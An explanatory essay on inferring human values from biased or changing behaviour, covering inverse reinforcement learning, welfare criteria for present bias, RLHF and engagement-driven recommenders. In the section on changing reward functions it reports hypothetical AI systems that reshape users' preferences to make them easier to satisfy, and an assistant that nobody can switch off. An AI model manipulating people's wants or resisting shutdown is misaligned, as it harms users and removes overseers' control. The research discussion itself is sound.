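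A wrong value of the softmax parameter α meets even the stronger standard. Someone who gets up on 73% of mornings values getting up one unit more than sleeping if α = 1, but only 0.2 units more if α = 5. A wrong α multiplies every difference in value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that when the assumed model is softmax, this is the only error that meets the stronger standard.

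By the weaker standard, assuming softmax works for a much wider range of behaviour. The inferred reward has the right best policies as long as, in every situation, the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one more often than any other. For example, someone might choose the better of two options 60% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax will correctly infer which option is better, but will think the person cares as much about choosing a sandwich as about choosing a job.

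A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error at all by either standard.

Time inconsistency breaks the condition for the weaker standard, because it can make a person take the worse action more often than the better one. After joining, Carl, the naive gym member from the earlier example, goes home 73% of the time. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 units more than going home. An observer who assumes softmax choice and γ = 0.9 will infer that going home is better.

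### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard models, a small error in the assumed discount factor is not guaranteed to do little harm, provided that the person's actions sometimes affect what happens next. This holds however close the assumed and true values are, so it applies to an observer who assumes γ = 0.98 when the true value is 0.99.

An invented example shows how a small error can matter. Two people with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step can either walk past a room or step inside for a moment. The first finds going in slightly unpleasant, at −1. The second does too, but also gets 990 for entering and −1,000 for leaving one step later. Going in is therefore worth −1 + 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −1 to the second person as well, so the two behave identically.

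At γ = 0.98, going in is still worth −1 to the first person but −1 + 990 − 980 = 9 to the second. If we judge their rewards at that rate, the first should walk past and the second should go in. Both behave the same way, so the observer has no reason to treat them differently, and any single conclusion about the room is wrong for one of them. Judging at the true rate of 0.99 does not help, because the observer's model then allows a similar pair of explanations that disagree about the room.

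The hidden rewards are a case of potential shaping. If the person discounts at γ₁ and we judge the reward at γ₂, we can split what shaping adds to each step into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term cancels out at γ₂, but the last term does not. In the example, Φ is 1,000 inside the room, so (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 is left over. If the two rates differed by only 0.001, the hidden rewards would need to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

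Skalse and Abate also measure the error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that an observer with any error in the discount rate has no guarantee of inferring a reward function less than 0.5 from the true one. At a distance of 0.5, two reward functions are almost unrelated. They prove the same for an observer who is slightly wrong about how actions lead to new states.

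An observer who infers the reward using the wrong exponential discount rate and then plans with that same rate in the same environment will recommend whatever the person already does most often. In the room example, this would be good advice. The error does harm when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount rate or in a new environment, and such uses are a major reason to infer a reward.

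Small errors in recording behaviour can be just as serious on this scale. If someone gets up on 50.1% of mornings and the observer records 49.9%, the inferred preference is the reverse of the real one. The scale doesn't measure how strong preferences are, so this counts as a complete error even though the person hardly cares either way.

### What standard methods infer from biased agents

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) tested standard IRL on simulated people with two sets of rewards. System 1, which is fast and automatic, values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. System 2, which is slow and deliberate, values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but loses ψ units of reward for each unit it denies system 1.

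If the food is within reach, system 2 values the smoothie at 1 − ψ and the donut at −1, so it chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. System 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2 (γ = 0.6 versus 0.99), so resisting the donut is easier when the choice is made in advance. The limit on ψ rises to 3.3 one step ahead and 5.4 two steps ahead. A person with ψ = 5, the value in the experiment, would choose the smoothie two steps in advance but the donut on the spot.

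Peysakhovich placed these agents on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Starting from the corner, they took a detour around the donut to reach the smoothie, but when they started close to the donut, they ate it. Peysakhovich then gave 50 of their routes and the true discount rates to standard IRL, which inferred that the agents liked donuts, because a consistent planner would eat a nearby donut only if it were rewarding.

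An assistant that relied on this inference would give the person a donut rather than nothing, and system 2 would be worse off. Peysakhovich argues this from the inferred rewards but does not simulate the assistant. The argument also assumes that system 2's rewards are the person's true rewards.

When IRL used the correct two-system model, it learned that only system 1 liked donuts. Peysakhovich also tried nearly correct models, which were wrong only about whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will overrule it later. A model that assumed anticipation ranked the preferences correctly even for agents without it. A model that assumed no anticipation, applied to agents that had it, led to conclusions as wrong as those of standard IRL.

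*Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested a popular algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, on several kinds of simulated agent. The algorithm looks for rewards that would lead an agent to visit the same places as often as the demonstrator did, while assuming as little as possible about everything else. The agents acted in a 6-by-6 grid with a small, a medium and a big reward, and 20% of their actions were random.

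A nearly patient agent (γ = 0.995) reached the big reward on 46% of its routes, while an agent with γ = 0.9 reached it on only 9% and the medium reward on 73%. All the agents had the same rewards, but the algorithm recovered the big reward only from exponential discounters with γ above 0.95, because it treated the other agents' impatience as a lack of interest in that reward.

Zatezalo also compared routes planned with rewards inferred from biased agents against routes planned with rewards inferred from the nearly patient agent. The table shows the percentage of points that were close together on each pair of routes.

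| Demonstrator | Lowest similarity reported | Highest similarity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ from 0.2 to 0.9 | 20.7% | 44.7% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 24.7% | 39% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 30.6% | 42.6% |

The algorithm did about as badly on this measure with consistently impatient agents as with inconsistent ones. The measure is crude because it treats points up to 2.3 squares apart as close on a grid only six squares wide. Zatezalo also warns that the naive and sophisticated agents may not behave as they should, because there was not enough time to fully adapt the agentmodels.org program.

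### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

An observer who knows about a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including softmax noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a form of hyperbolic discounting. An observer who knew the exact bias then tried to infer the simulated person's rewards.

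In the driving simulation, a car had to merge with traffic, and the observer considered four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their rewards. Of those who planned three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the rest merged. The second column below shows the observer's average score converted to a probability, and the third shows a normalised score for driving with rewards that a second method inferred.

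| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Score when acting on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

There were four possibilities, so the observer would have guessed 25% without watching. Drivers with a short horizon that moves forward with them are time-inconsistent, like the reward-myopic agents in the agentmodels.org book, and this inconsistency made their preferences visible.

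Chan and colleagues also generated 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps, every departure from perfect planning except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfect planner.

This does not mean that biases usually help inference. Chan and colleagues compared perfect planning with each bias at its best strength, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. Ordinary softmax noise also beat perfect planning, and only optimism and an illusion of control, at their best strengths, beat softmax; the time-related biases did not. The study also had no separate naive and sophisticated versions of the hyperbolic discounters, because the formula for their choices does not include the delay.

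When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed softmax choice for people with other biases, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

In many cases, though, the observer did much better than this by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon, was better than assuming softmax.

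The walk past the donut shop shows both effects. Suppose three observers know the walker's other utilities but think the café could be worth anything from 0 to 16 to the walker. The walker is naive with k = 1. The table shows what each observer concludes from each possible walk, ignoring noise.

| Observed walk | Assumes naive, k = 1 (correct) | Assumes naive, k = 0.5 | Assumes consistent planning |
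|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the nearer donut shop | Below 8 | Below 7.3 | Below 4 |
| Towards the café, then into the second donut shop | 8 to 12 | 7.3 to 9.2 | No value fits |
| To the café by the short route | Above 12 | Above 9.2 | Above 4 |

If the walker were consistent, their walk would show only whether the café is worth more or less than 4, which leaves an average range of 10 units for its value. The naive walker's choices leave a range of 6 units if the observer knows about the bias.

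The observer who wrongly assumes consistency excludes the true value half the time. For example, if the café is worth 6, this observer becomes certain that it is worth less than 4, and would have done better not to watch. The observer who assumes k = 0.5 is wrong only 22% of the time, and by less than 3 units.

### Why the theory is more pessimistic

Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount rate removes the guarantee. Skalse and Abate require a model to work for every reward function, including one with a room that gives a reward of 990 on entry and −1,000 on exit. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, only three states had rewards, each reward had one of four values, and the observer knew this. Small errors in the model could do less damage there because the observer could not explain the behaviour by huge hidden rewards.

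In practice, an observer could get similar protection from a prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely, but how much protection depends on how good the prior is. Skalse and Abate discuss a weaker requirement, that the inferred reward be close to the true one with high probability, but their results for it are preliminary. Their main results assume unlimited data, and their standard models all discount exponentially.

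The two papers also have different standards of success. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is always close to the true one. When Chan and colleagues say that an approximate model may be enough, they mean that it does better than assuming softmax, though its errors can still be large. They acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model to gain from a bias.

The papers agree that an observer who treats a large systematic bias as noise can infer the wrong values.

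The harm done by a wrong model of the bias depends on how the inferred reward will be used. In Shah and colleagues' grids, an observer who wrongly assumed near-optimal planning could still find the best square when the discounters made no random errors. The observer would need to get much more right to recover every reward or predict behaviour on a new map.

None of these experiments used real people. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers do not know people's true rewards. If researchers inferred those rewards from behaviour or from what people say, a mistaken theory of human bias could distort the rewards used to check the theory.

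### People who are still learning

A person can also seem inconsistent because they are still learning what they like or how to get it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies what happens when an observer overlooks this.

In their simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons without knowing what they do. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana. Suppose the person presses A, gets a banana, and then presses B. An observer who thinks the person already understands the buttons sees one choice for apples and one for bananas, and learns nothing about which fruit they prefer. An observer who knows the person is learning sees them switch after getting a banana, and infers that they prefer apples.

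The learner's choices are informative even if both buttons give apples and bananas at random. Someone who knew the buttons were random would have no reason to prefer either one, so their choices would show nothing about their tastes.

Giles and Chan then simulated learners on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When the observer assumed the learners already knew the grid, this probability was still only slightly above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations were the most misleading. Treating an experienced person as a learner also led to poor inferences.

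In most cases, an observer who allowed for learning did well, even when wrong about the details of how the person learned. As with Chan and colleagues' biases, learning could make behaviour more informative. Learners revealed more than experienced people when choices were noisy, but less when choices were reliable. Giles and Chan think their results support the common practice of letting people try out a task before researchers record them.

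Outside the laboratory, an observer may not know whether someone is learning or giving in to temptation. Suppose a student signs up for a 7 a.m. swimming class, goes twice and then stays in bed. A student who has discovered that they dislike swimming will not sign up next term, while one who is naive and present-biased probably will. A student who has learned to expect their own weakness may also not sign up, but might accept a binding commitment to attend, which someone who dislikes swimming would refuse.

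## Which of a person's conflicting preferences are their values?

Calling the late riser's choice to stay in bed a bias favours the preference they had when they set the alarm. The mathematics does not require this. A single reward function can explain both setting the alarm and staying in bed, so an observer who has recovered it still has to decide which choice to help with. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

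Ericson and Laibson write of "present-focused" preferences and avoid the word "bias" because it implies in advance that the behaviour is a mistake. They list the right standard of welfare among the open questions in their field.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) present the case for trusting choices made in advance and the case for trusting choices made in the moment. People who choose in advance are distant from the experience, which protects them from whatever causes lapses of self-control. But they may also think about a reward too abstractly, and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that no pattern of choices can settle which argument is right.

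### Siding with the planner

Economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model often judge a person's welfare by the long-run criterion, which is what that person would choose if β were 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin motivated it by imagining a period before the first decision, when the person has nothing to choose yet and so no reason to favour one later period over another.

Suppose getting up at six causes discomfort worth −6 and brings benefits worth 10 later in the day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. At six, the person values getting up at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so they stay in bed. On any earlier night, the discomfort and the benefits are both in the future, so they value getting up at 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2. The person therefore wants to stay in bed when six o'clock comes, but wants to get up at every moment before it. In the afternoon they will also wish they had got up, though this is weaker evidence of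 their values because the discomfort is over by then.

The criterion does not always favour restraint. It supports the choice of the Chennai drivers who gave up income to keep their sobriety pay. But about half of the drivers preferred a flat 120 rupees, and if some of them wanted to drink even when they thought about it in advance, then by this criterion they should drink.

The planner's view also depends on when the plan is made. The hyperbolic discounter who had to choose between $100 and $110 changed their mind nine days before the first payment, so even two plans made in advance can conflict. We could keep choosing an earlier planner, but we would end up with one who hardly discounts at all, and it isn't obvious why such a planner should decide how much a person of thirty may spend.

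### Regretting too much self-control

Some people later wish they had followed their plans less strictly. The consumer researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that regret about choosing work or thrift over pleasure tends to grow with time, as guilt about indulgence fades and the sense of having missed out gets stronger. In related research, they found that students looking back on a recent winter break tended to regret not having worked or studied more, while alumni looking back forty years tended to regret not having travelled and enjoyed themselves more.

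This counts against the long-run criterion, whose appeal depends partly on the idea that people will later be glad they followed their long-run preferences. It matters most for saving, where a plan can last for decades and people can't relive those years, and less for sleep. Most of the students in Avery and colleagues' study who had stayed up past their ideal bedtime had some regrets about it, and few people of sixty will remember a particular late night so fondly that they no longer regret it.

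The findings do not show that people's preferences in the moment are right, either. An alumnus who wishes he had travelled no longer has to pay for the ticket or sit the exam he was studying for. People looking back may neglect the past burdens of a choice, just as people with present bias neglect future ones.

### Keeping only the rankings that never change

Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting a person's choices where those choices are consistent and accepting that the rest are ambiguous. They treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what someone picks but not how well off the chosen option makes them. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any ancillary condition.

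The rule doesn't rank getting up against sleeping in for the late riser, because the person chooses to get up when deciding at night and to sleep in when deciding at six. It can still rank sleeping until eight above lying awake until eight. The rule never overrules a choice, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options.

They also work out what the rule implies for people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences. Suppose someone can have a pleasure now or wait for a reward worth 10. The periods are days, β is 0.95, and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. The long-run criterion recommends waiting whenever the pleasure is worth less than 10. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives these limits:

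| Wait for the reward | Waiting is better if the pleasure is worth | Taking the pleasure is better if it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Less than 9.5 | More than 9.5 |
| 30 days | Less than 2.1 | More than 9.5 |
| 1 year | Less than a ten-millionth | More than 9.5 |

Anything between the two limits is unranked. The gap grows because a plan to wait thirty days can fail on any day. The person may foresee that on day 29 they would accept slightly more than 9.5 to avoid waiting one more day, that on day 28 they would accept slightly less than that, and so on back to today. If such offers are possible, someone who correctly predicts their own choices may take a pleasure worth 2.2 now, although they would commit to waiting if they could. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may be useful only over short periods, for questions about procrastination but not retirement.

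In the right-hand column, when the pleasure is worth 9.7, the rule ranks taking it as better, which is the opposite of the long-run criterion. This is because the record starts on the day the pleasure is available, so it includes no choice made before the temptation arises. If the record started one day earlier, it would include such a choice, and the two options would be unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices that seem unreliable, which would allow the analyst to rank more options. Excluding whatever a man chooses after six drinks seems reasonable. But he was sober when he chose the first drink, and excluding that choice because he gave in to temptation would already assume which of his preferences are his values.

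### Doubts about the inner planner

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the search for a person's true preferences. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full information, attention, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how that agent is supposed to reason.

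They illustrate this with Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who is just like Joe but has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the display would still affect his choice. It might, because Joe's taste for cake does not come from a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, the late riser could be perfectly informed and still want to stay in a warm bed. Perfect self-control would get them up only if we had already decided that self-control means acting on the preference for getting up.

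Infante and colleagues also use a version of Read and Van Leeuwen's snack experiment, in which workers chose snacks to receive at a set time a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. Both groups were planning a week ahead, so siding with the planner would not tell us which snack to deliver. Similarly, Avery and colleagues' students set themselves earlier bedtimes if they received the questionnaire before noon.

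Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. When people pay more than they need to for identical electricity, it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because prices rank the options objectively. Someone saving for retirement can make the same kind of mistake by choosing the more expensive of two identical funds. But prices don't show whether it is better to spend the money at thirty or at seventy.

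*The econ within or the econ above* replies that economists can purify preferences without an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This makes the project less mysterious as psychology, but it still doesn't tell us which preference to help someone satisfy at six in the morning, because wanting to get up early and wanting to sleep late would each be coherent if held all the time.

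### When resisting temptation is painful

The views so far treat the discomfort of getting up as a cost, but they ignore the effort of overcoming the wish to stay in bed. Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation includes it. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, describe the model with two functions. One, u, is how much the person would want an option if they could commit to it in advance. The other, v, is how tempting the option is. The value of having a set of options is then:

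(largest u + v among the options) − (largest v among the options)

The person picks the option with the largest u + v. Picking anything except the most tempting option has a self-control cost, which is the difference in v between the two. Suppose getting up has u = 3 and v = 0, while staying in bed has u = 0 and v = 5. There are three ways the morning might go:

| What happens | Benefit u | Cost of self-control | Total |
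|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper stays in bed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A friend talks the sleeper into getting up | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| The sleeper had arranged not to have the choice | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Giving in is therefore the best thing to do once the temptation is there at six, and a friend who urges the sleeper to resist makes the morning worse. Under the long-run criterion, the friend would be helping. Under both views, it is better to remove the option the night before, if this ends the temptation.

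A sleeper who locks away the temptation and later gives in to it could fit either model. Only Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model explains why someone would keep biscuits out of the house even though they would resist them. A present-biased person who expected to resist would not care whether the biscuits were there. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Toussaert that found evidence for the self-control model. They also extend the model to people who underestimate how tempting an option will be and therefore see too little reason to avoid it.

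This probably matters more in some of the three examples than in others. Sitting sober in a bar could be miserable for a heavy drinker, so advice to drink less could do harm unless it came with a way to avoid the bar. Leaving money in a savings account takes constant effort for some people and none for others. An assistant would have to estimate how hard it is for a person to resist, which is difficult to observe in people who usually give in.

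### Does an earlier self have any authority?

All of these views assume that one person has conflicting preferences. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present state of mind, a view called time-slice rationality. On this view, last night's plan has no more authority this morning than another person's plan would. A late riser who ignores the alarm is not irrational for doing so, even if a series of such choices turns out badly, just as a group can do badly when each member acts sensibly.

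This does not mean that the self who is choosing should always get their way. If last night's self is like another person, then so is tomorrow's, and someone who drinks all evening gives the hangover to a person who had no say. We still need a way to weigh the selves against each other.

One method is to approve a change only if it makes no self worse off. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this gives a strange result for saving when each self cares only about the present and the future. If a person plans to consume nothing until the last day of life and everything on that day, the method rejects every alternative. Any other plan would leave the last self with less, and that self does not care about earlier consumption.

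Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. In the numerical example above, getting up is worth 2 to the person at night and −1 at six. With equal weights, the average is 0.5, so they should get up. But if the person at six gives themselves a weight of 0.8, the average is −0.4, so they should stay in bed.

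In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think this approach makes real progress but raise the same difficulty. If people can reconsider the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights may produce inconsistent plans. The selves that disagreed about when to get up would then disagree about how much each of them counts.

Richard Holton and Michael Bratman give plans more authority. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. He defines weakness of will as revising a resolution too readily. Temptation often changes what people think is best, as well as what they want, so if we ask the drinker in the bar for his considered opinion, he may only give us the one that temptation produced. The resolution is useful because it lets him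 refuse a drink without reconsidering.

Bratman has long argued that intentions let people coordinate their actions over time. He suggests that someone has a reason to keep to a plan if they can foresee being glad they did and regretting it if they did not. This test supports getting up and, on most evenings, refusing a drink. It can also rule out a plan that the person foresees regretting, such as working every weekend.

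However, the result of this test depends on when we ask about regret. In Kivetz and Keinan's study, students and alumni looked back on similar holidays and tended to regret opposite things. The answer has little time to change when a plan's effects end within hours, but it may change several times for a savings plan.

### Rewards that change, and systems that change them

Alignment researchers study these questions because a system that helps someone over months or years has to choose which of that person's conflicting wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this instruction and order fast food.

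They study such cases with a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change. The reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can affect that state. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have.

This problem is broader than time-inconsistent discounting. Carroll and colleagues note that Strotz kept people's underlying preferences fixed and explained their changes of mind by how they discount. A hyperbolic discounter has the same underlying preferences on both days, whereas Alice may have stopped caring about her health, and the assistant may have caused that change.

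Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system:

| Objective | Whose evaluation of each step counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Gives even more reason to change them, since earlier objections count for nothing |
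| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Cannot help them develop any better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step, ignoring all later ones | Makes the system less capable, and some influence still pays off at once |
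| Privileged reward | A single reward function that someone has selected as correct | Someone has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

A system trained on real-time reward could learn that soothing Alice's worries about health brings more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, even though such reward seems to respect whoever she is at the moment. In a numerical example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but showing them to him makes him want more. The first one reduces total reward by 100 units and each later one adds 100, so with three or more steps the best policy is to make him want them.

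Using only the initial reward does not prevent harmful influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The table also covers the methods in earlier sections. Carroll and colleagues classify ordinary IRL as roughly an initial-reward method, on the assumption that demonstrating a task does not change what a person wants. They classify Evans and colleagues' work on correcting for biases as privileged reward. That objective works well if the right reward function is selected, but selecting it is a moral judgement. When the model of the three lunchtime walks favours the café, someone still has to decide that the walker should have the café.

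ParetoUD is the closest to Bernheim and Rangel's rule because it relies on agreement between different versions of a person. Ordering the fast food goes against Alice's earlier wishes, and refusing goes against her later ones. Finding a healthy meal that she likes just as much would satisfy both. Similarly, for the late riser, the heating could come on at half past five. When no such option exists, the system can only do nothing, a drawback similar to that of Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

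Two tests for nudges show how much the answer depends on which moments we include. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Sunstein approve of a nudge if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can change that judgement, and asks for agreement both before and after. Suppose someone asks a friend in the evening to drag them out of bed at six, and thanks the friend at noon. This passes Pettigrew's test if we ask in the evening and at noon, but it fails the demand for unanimity because the person objects at six.

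As Carroll and colleagues point out, an AI assistant could also commit to a plan more firmly than a person can, if nobody can switch it off. Alice would then have a powerful commitment device, which would hold her to bad resolutions as well as good ones.

Carroll and colleagues built small examples to expose failures in the eight objectives, so the results show that each can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the system knows every reward function and how each action would change it. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with complete knowledge. They think there may be no single correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

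### From preferences to good assistance

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take this further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade price against comfort. They also accept that a change of preference is easy to handle when it comes from learning something, because an assistant can aim for what the person would want if they were better informed.

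People's preferences can also change without their becoming better informed, as when they drift, adopt new ways of life, or adapt to an addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding up the preferences of a person's time-slices solves this, because it leaves open how much weight each time-slice should get. It also ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person instead of a series of conscious moments. The late riser, for example, has one body and one life to arrange around when they get up.

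Ordinary reward functions cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise or a resolution. If someone values doing what they resolved to do, a reward that depends only on the current state and action will not capture this unless the state includes a record of the resolution.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and having society decide what that ideal includes. They suggest a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and does not pretend to know the right answer when a choice is hard. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating the person. They also favour models of human planning that give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

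This helps in some of our cases. When Alice asks for fast food, a good assistant might remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she has changed her mind. A resolution someone reached over months would count for more than one they made on New Year's Eve. But if a sleeper who is known to value early mornings asks for silence when the alarm rings, the advice to put values before requests conflicts with the advice to respect autonomy, and whoever hears the request has to choose between them.

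Later papers mostly accept that preferences change and look for ways to judge the changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow the moral preferences a person expressed most recently, those they expressed earlier, or some combination. It argues that telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires knowing what caused them. A later decision deserves more weight if the person has since formed a clearer view, and less if they overlooked information they had considered before.

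*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves the question from one person to a whole population, whose values may shift between generations. It quotes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case for individuals. It describes preferences as layered across time horizons, with no obvious way to tell which layer has authority, and as partly created by interacting with the system. If alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that shapes what people want can count as aligned, just like one that respects their preferences. For example, an assistant could satisfy Alice completely by persuading her to stop caring about her health.

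## How does the problem appear in recommender systems and chatbots?

Few deployed systems run inverse reinforcement learning as textbooks describe it, but many infer what people want from what they click on or how they rate an answer. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes this as optimising for revealed preferences, because the algorithm treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet. This is a crude model of behaviour, since it does not distinguish people who watch videos until 1 a.m. against their own resolution from people who love watching them that late.

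### Ratings are choices too

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, to these comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption about the person comparing answers A and B is:

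P(prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is softmax choice with two actions and α = 1. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score it one unit higher than B, and treats the other 27% of judgements as random error. Fitting a reward model is therefore a simple form of IRL, in which the person makes a single choice and the developer doesn't have to model how the person plans. Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model but use the same comparisons and assumption about errors.

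An answer can still have later consequences, and its rating depends on how much weight the user gives them. Suppose a user with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 asks for advice. Answer A brings a pleasure of 4 now and a harm of 6 next week, while answer B brings neither. When rating the answers, the user values A at 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 and so prefers it 73% of the time. Without present bias, A would be worth −2. More ratings would only increase the reward model's confidence that A is better.

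### When longer sessions make people worse off

A platform can harm its users in this way even if its designers want only to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

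In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item has an average value of v to the reflective side for as long as that side stays interested, which it does with probability q after each item. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once the reflective side has had enough, the person leaves, unless the last item appealed to the impulsive side. This happens with probability p, and the person then moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average:

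session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted to see, and the second covers the items they saw because they couldn't stop. The reflective side foresees this and stays away from the platform if the net benefit would be negative.

For example, let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the person wants to see five items on average. The table shows the effect of choosing increasingly moreish content.

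| Moreishness p | Average items seen | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would think its platform was improving until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

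The platform could also raise the session length from five items to nine by making its content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, the user sees nine items and wants to see all of them, for a net benefit of 9. The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether it has done this or raised p to 0.8, which would give the user a net benefit of only 1.

Moreish content can benefit the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p in the example. The user then does best at p = 0.55, with a net benefit of 6.5 from about six items. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to 0.9, where the user sees more than fourteen items and gets no net benefit.

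A gap between engagement and benefit does not by itself show that users have inconsistent preferences. Someone whose preferences are consistent may spend longer watching a series of short videos that explains a repair slowly than watching a single good video, and still benefit less.

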